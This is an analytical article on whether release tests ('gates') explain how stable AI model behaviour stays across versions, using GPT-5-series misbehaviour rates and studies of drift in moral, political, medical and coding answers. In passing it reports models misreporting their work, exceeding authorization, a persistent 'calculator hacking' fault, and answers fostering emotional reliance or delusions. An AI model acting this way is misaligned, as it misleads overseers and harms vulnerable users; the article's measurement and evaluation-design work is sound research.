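All of these rates are low, and the figures for extremism rest on very few cases. The median change was a factor of about 1.5 from one release to the next and about 2.2 over all three successions. If each release had moved the rates in an independent random direction, we would expect a factor of about 1.9 over three successions. A gate that held the rates close to a fixed standard would have kept that factor closer to 1.5. Nine categories are too few to settle the matter, but the changes look more like accumulating drift than correction toward a fixed standard.

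There is some sign that a regression was corrected one release late. On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in eight of the nine categories, according to scores that OpenAI later recalculated to make them comparable. Its failure rate on hate, for example, rose from 11.7 to 15.9 percent. OpenAI released it anyway, and GPT-5.2 then did better than GPT-5.1 in all eight categories, with a failure rate on hate of 2.1 percent. Among real users, however, the rates fell in only five of those eight, and with GPT-5.4 the rate for hate returned to its GPT-5.1 level.

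A model's rates also changed from week to week while it was in service. In the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one release to the next, although the largest changes occurred between releases. OpenAI adjusted system prompts during this period, and users' questions changed too, so the weekly variation does not show that the models themselves were unstable. Because of this variation, a comparison of two releases depends partly on which weeks the researchers choose.

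### Factual, moral and political answers

Independent researchers have compared versions of chatbots since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and again in June. According to Kaplan, they reported large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions twice, and the answers differed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another.

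Those figures are a useful correction to simple measures of change. *RADE* (2026) proposes one such measure, the probability that two successive versions treat a request differently:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with request *x*, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. If running the same version twice gives different outcomes on 7 percent of requests, a *D* of 7 percent between versions is no evidence that they differ. *D* also doesn't measure changes in the content of answers, because two answers count as the same outcome even if one is wrong.

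Changes in content can matter a great deal in medicine. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put 12 clinical scenarios to three chatbots between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the answers closer to medical guidelines and others took them further away. Some of the changes may be random, since a chatbot's answers can vary even without an update.

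Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used five tests related to trustworthiness, each with three prompt wordings, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 scored answers. Scores changed between neighboring generations by clearly more than chance would explain if the models had stayed the same. The result held when the researchers left out any one test or family.

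Stability also varies by task within one family. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial of several Claude models on programming tasks. Database query and login functions stayed stable across versions, but tasks that required data in a fixed format did not. One version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and some returned empty data where an older model had filled it in. A database function by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a test of safe text encoding the next.

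Hidden changes to the system that runs a model complicate any comparison of versions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a fixed Claude model at the low-effort setting reasoned before answering on 59 percent of attempts in June, but on none later.

Political judgments seem to be fairly stable over short periods. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several chatbots scored the same items repeatedly in the weeks before the US midterm elections. After 25 days, the scores that Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus gave to presidential actions had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. On any one day, these models differed from the others by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Much of the movement appeared after one day, probably because the items came in a different order, and the scores changed little after that.

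This suggests that each model has its own political leanings, but not that its successor will share them. The evidence on morality covers more models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies gave systematically different weights to values such as loyalty. It also found that at every major company, larger and more capable models judged dilemmas less like the human comparison group did. The study used few questions and few answers per model, so the trend is tentative. If it is real, models across the industry have drifted in the same direction on a trait that their developers probably did not gate releases on.

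### Other causes of stability

Where successive models do agree, at least four other things could explain it:

- Developers reuse much of the data, so each new model learns many of the same habits from the same text.
- They may reuse a *reward model*, a model that rates answers during training, and so keep rewarding the same qualities.
- They train successive models to follow the same written specification.
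- The same staff choose the data, write the examples and decide what looks right.

Some evidence favors shared data over gating as an explanation for stability between releases. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and tried several ways of shifting their positions. Changing the language of the question worked best, which suggests that the models had learned some positions from the text in each language. A release gate would not normally produce this pattern unless the developer applied different standards to different languages.

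The differences between companies' models on moral questions are consistent with an influence from post-training, which involves reward models, specifications and staff. OpenAI trains its models directly on the Model Spec by having them work through many examples of how its principles apply. If GPT-6 Astra and its successor both follow a principle in the Spec, each may have learned it in training, before its release tests.

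Calculator hacking lasted through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although no developer would have used a gate to preserve it. Presumably something in the training carried over or kept rewarding it. If training can preserve a fault that the developer wants to remove, it can preserve good habits in the same way.

A developer could separate these causes by changing one at a time. It could train two candidates on the same data with different reward models, and two more on different data with the same reward model, and see which pair is more alike. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, 2025) uses a design of this kind to trace how models acquire values in post-training, separating the effects of the training algorithm from those of the data. Outsiders can make a cruder comparison between developers. If a company's new model resembles a competitor's as closely as its own predecessor, the company's gate cannot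 explain much of the new model's resemblance to that predecessor.

### Gated and ungated traits

Comparing traits that can block a release with traits that can't is a direct way to look for the gate's own effect. The blocking traits should change less between releases, and if the gate is one-sided, they should rarely get much worse.

The GPT-5 figures allow a rough test of whether gating makes behavior more stable. Nine of the 20 kinds of misbehavior were forbidden content that OpenAI's difficult prompts covered, so they influenced launch decisions. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, their rates changed by a median factor of about 1.4, compared with about 1.9 for another nine kinds, all conduct that the prompts did not cover. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few categories it could easily be due to chance.

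The direction of the changes doesn't suggest a strict gate. Of the 13 large changes in the rates of forbidden content across the three successions, eight were increases and five were decreases. A gate that rejected any candidate much worse than its predecessor would have left mostly decreases. OpenAI may instead have compared these rates with a fixed safety limit, and a rate can triple while staying far below such a limit.

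This comparison is also biased in a way that more data would not correct. Developers gate the traits they care about most and work hardest on the same traits in training, so gated traits might be more stable even if nobody ever blocked a release. A developer could avoid this bias by choosing at random which traits to gate. For example, if it had written 20 new tests for traits it considers about equally important, it could let ten of them, picked at random, block releases. It could record the results of the other ten without showing them to the staff who train the next models.

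If the gate nearly halved the spread of a single step, as in the example of 25 releases, the developer would need about 22 steps from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With ten traits per group, three successions would be enough, since they would provide 30 steps for each group. In practice the experiment would probably take longer, because related traits tend to move together. Hate, harassment, extremism and sexual content involving minors all rose in GPT-5.1, fell in GPT-5.2 and rose again in GPT-5.4, so they provide less information than four independent traits would.

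A developer should not let serious faults through for the sake of an experiment. It could restrict the random choice to minor traits, such as wordiness or needless requests for confirmation, but the results might then not apply to dangerous traits.

### Before and after a test

A developer could also track one trait across releases, before and after changes in that trait became a reason to block a release. If gating stabilizes the trait, it should vary less afterwards.

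OpenAI announced in October 2025 that emotional reliance and mental health would become part of its standard safety tests. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, both released after that announcement, the rate of answers encouraging emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, and the rate of answers reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2. The new tests evidently did not keep either rate from rising, though they may have prevented a larger rise. We would need comparable rates for several earlier models to know how much these rates varied before the new tests.

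OpenAI reports a more favorable result. It built tests from incidents with a model that works for long periods, and says that better performance on those tests led to safer behavior in real use. But the company also paused internal use of that model, changed its training and rebuilt its monitoring, so the tests may explain only part of the improvement.

Timing also makes it hard to tell whether a test caused an improvement. Developers usually add a test just after a fault has been at its worst, when it would tend to move back toward its average even without the test. Public pressure can also lead a company to change several things at once. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* suggests that company policy caused the change it found in OpenAI's models within two months, since the change followed lawsuits and intense criticism. An improvement after a new test could likewise be due to the criticism that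 led to the test.

A developer can reduce both problems by running the new test on all its old models. This would show whether the trait was already improving and how much it usually varied. If the developer also introduced several tests in a random order, one with each release, it could check whether each trait became steadier when its own test began.

### Rejected candidates

Comparing the candidates a developer released with all those it tested is the most informative way to judge how much gating explains. If gating keeps a trait stable, the released candidates should differ from their predecessors on that trait less, on average, than all tested candidates do.

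The size of the reduction depends on how many candidates fail. The table uses the earlier model of a two-sided gate, in which steps follow a bell curve and candidates fail only because of the trait in question.

| Share of candidates rejected | Reduction in the spread of accepted steps |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4 percent |
| 5 percent | 13 percent |
| 10 percent | 21 percent |
| 32 percent | 46 percent |

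If nearly every candidate passes, the gate explains little of the stability between releases. A real gate has many tests, and rejecting a model for failing the programming tests has almost no effect on an unrelated trait such as tone. Even a gate that rejects one candidate in ten may therefore do very little to stabilize most traits.

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has released at least eight flagship models and publicly cancelled one candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra. That would be a rejection rate of about 11 percent, but nobody outside the company knows how many candidates failed without an announcement. The cancellation concerned the model's honesty about its work and whether it stayed within its authorization, so it is weak evidence that gating stabilizes any other behavior.

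Most candidates may pass because staff know about the tests and train for them, in which case a low failure rate is a sign that the gate works. Failure rates alone can't show whether this is happening. To check, the developer would need to record each candidate's score at its first test, before any retraining, and compare the spread of those scores before and after the test became blocking. If the spread narrowed, the gate was influencing candidates before they reached it.

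### What only developers can measure

Outsiders can measure how much released models differ, though less accurately than the developers. Williams and colleagues tried their simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64 percent of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

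Outsiders also usually lack the full chain of thought, which the grader used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the nine kinds of conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance. Neither method works for very rare faults, and OpenAI does not expect even its own simulation to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

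For open models, researchers can keep a copy of every release and test them all under the same conditions, as Fan and colleagues did. This rules out hidden updates, but it leaves out the candidates that the developer rejected.

Only developers have those candidates' first scores. They also know how many candidates failed, which test each one failed, and whether staff then retrained it, discarded it or changed the threshold. They know when each test became blocking and which data and reward models two releases shared. A developer could publish most of this without revealing how it trains its models. If a system card gave the number of candidates tested and the range of their first scores on each blocking test, readers could make a first estimate of the gate's effect.
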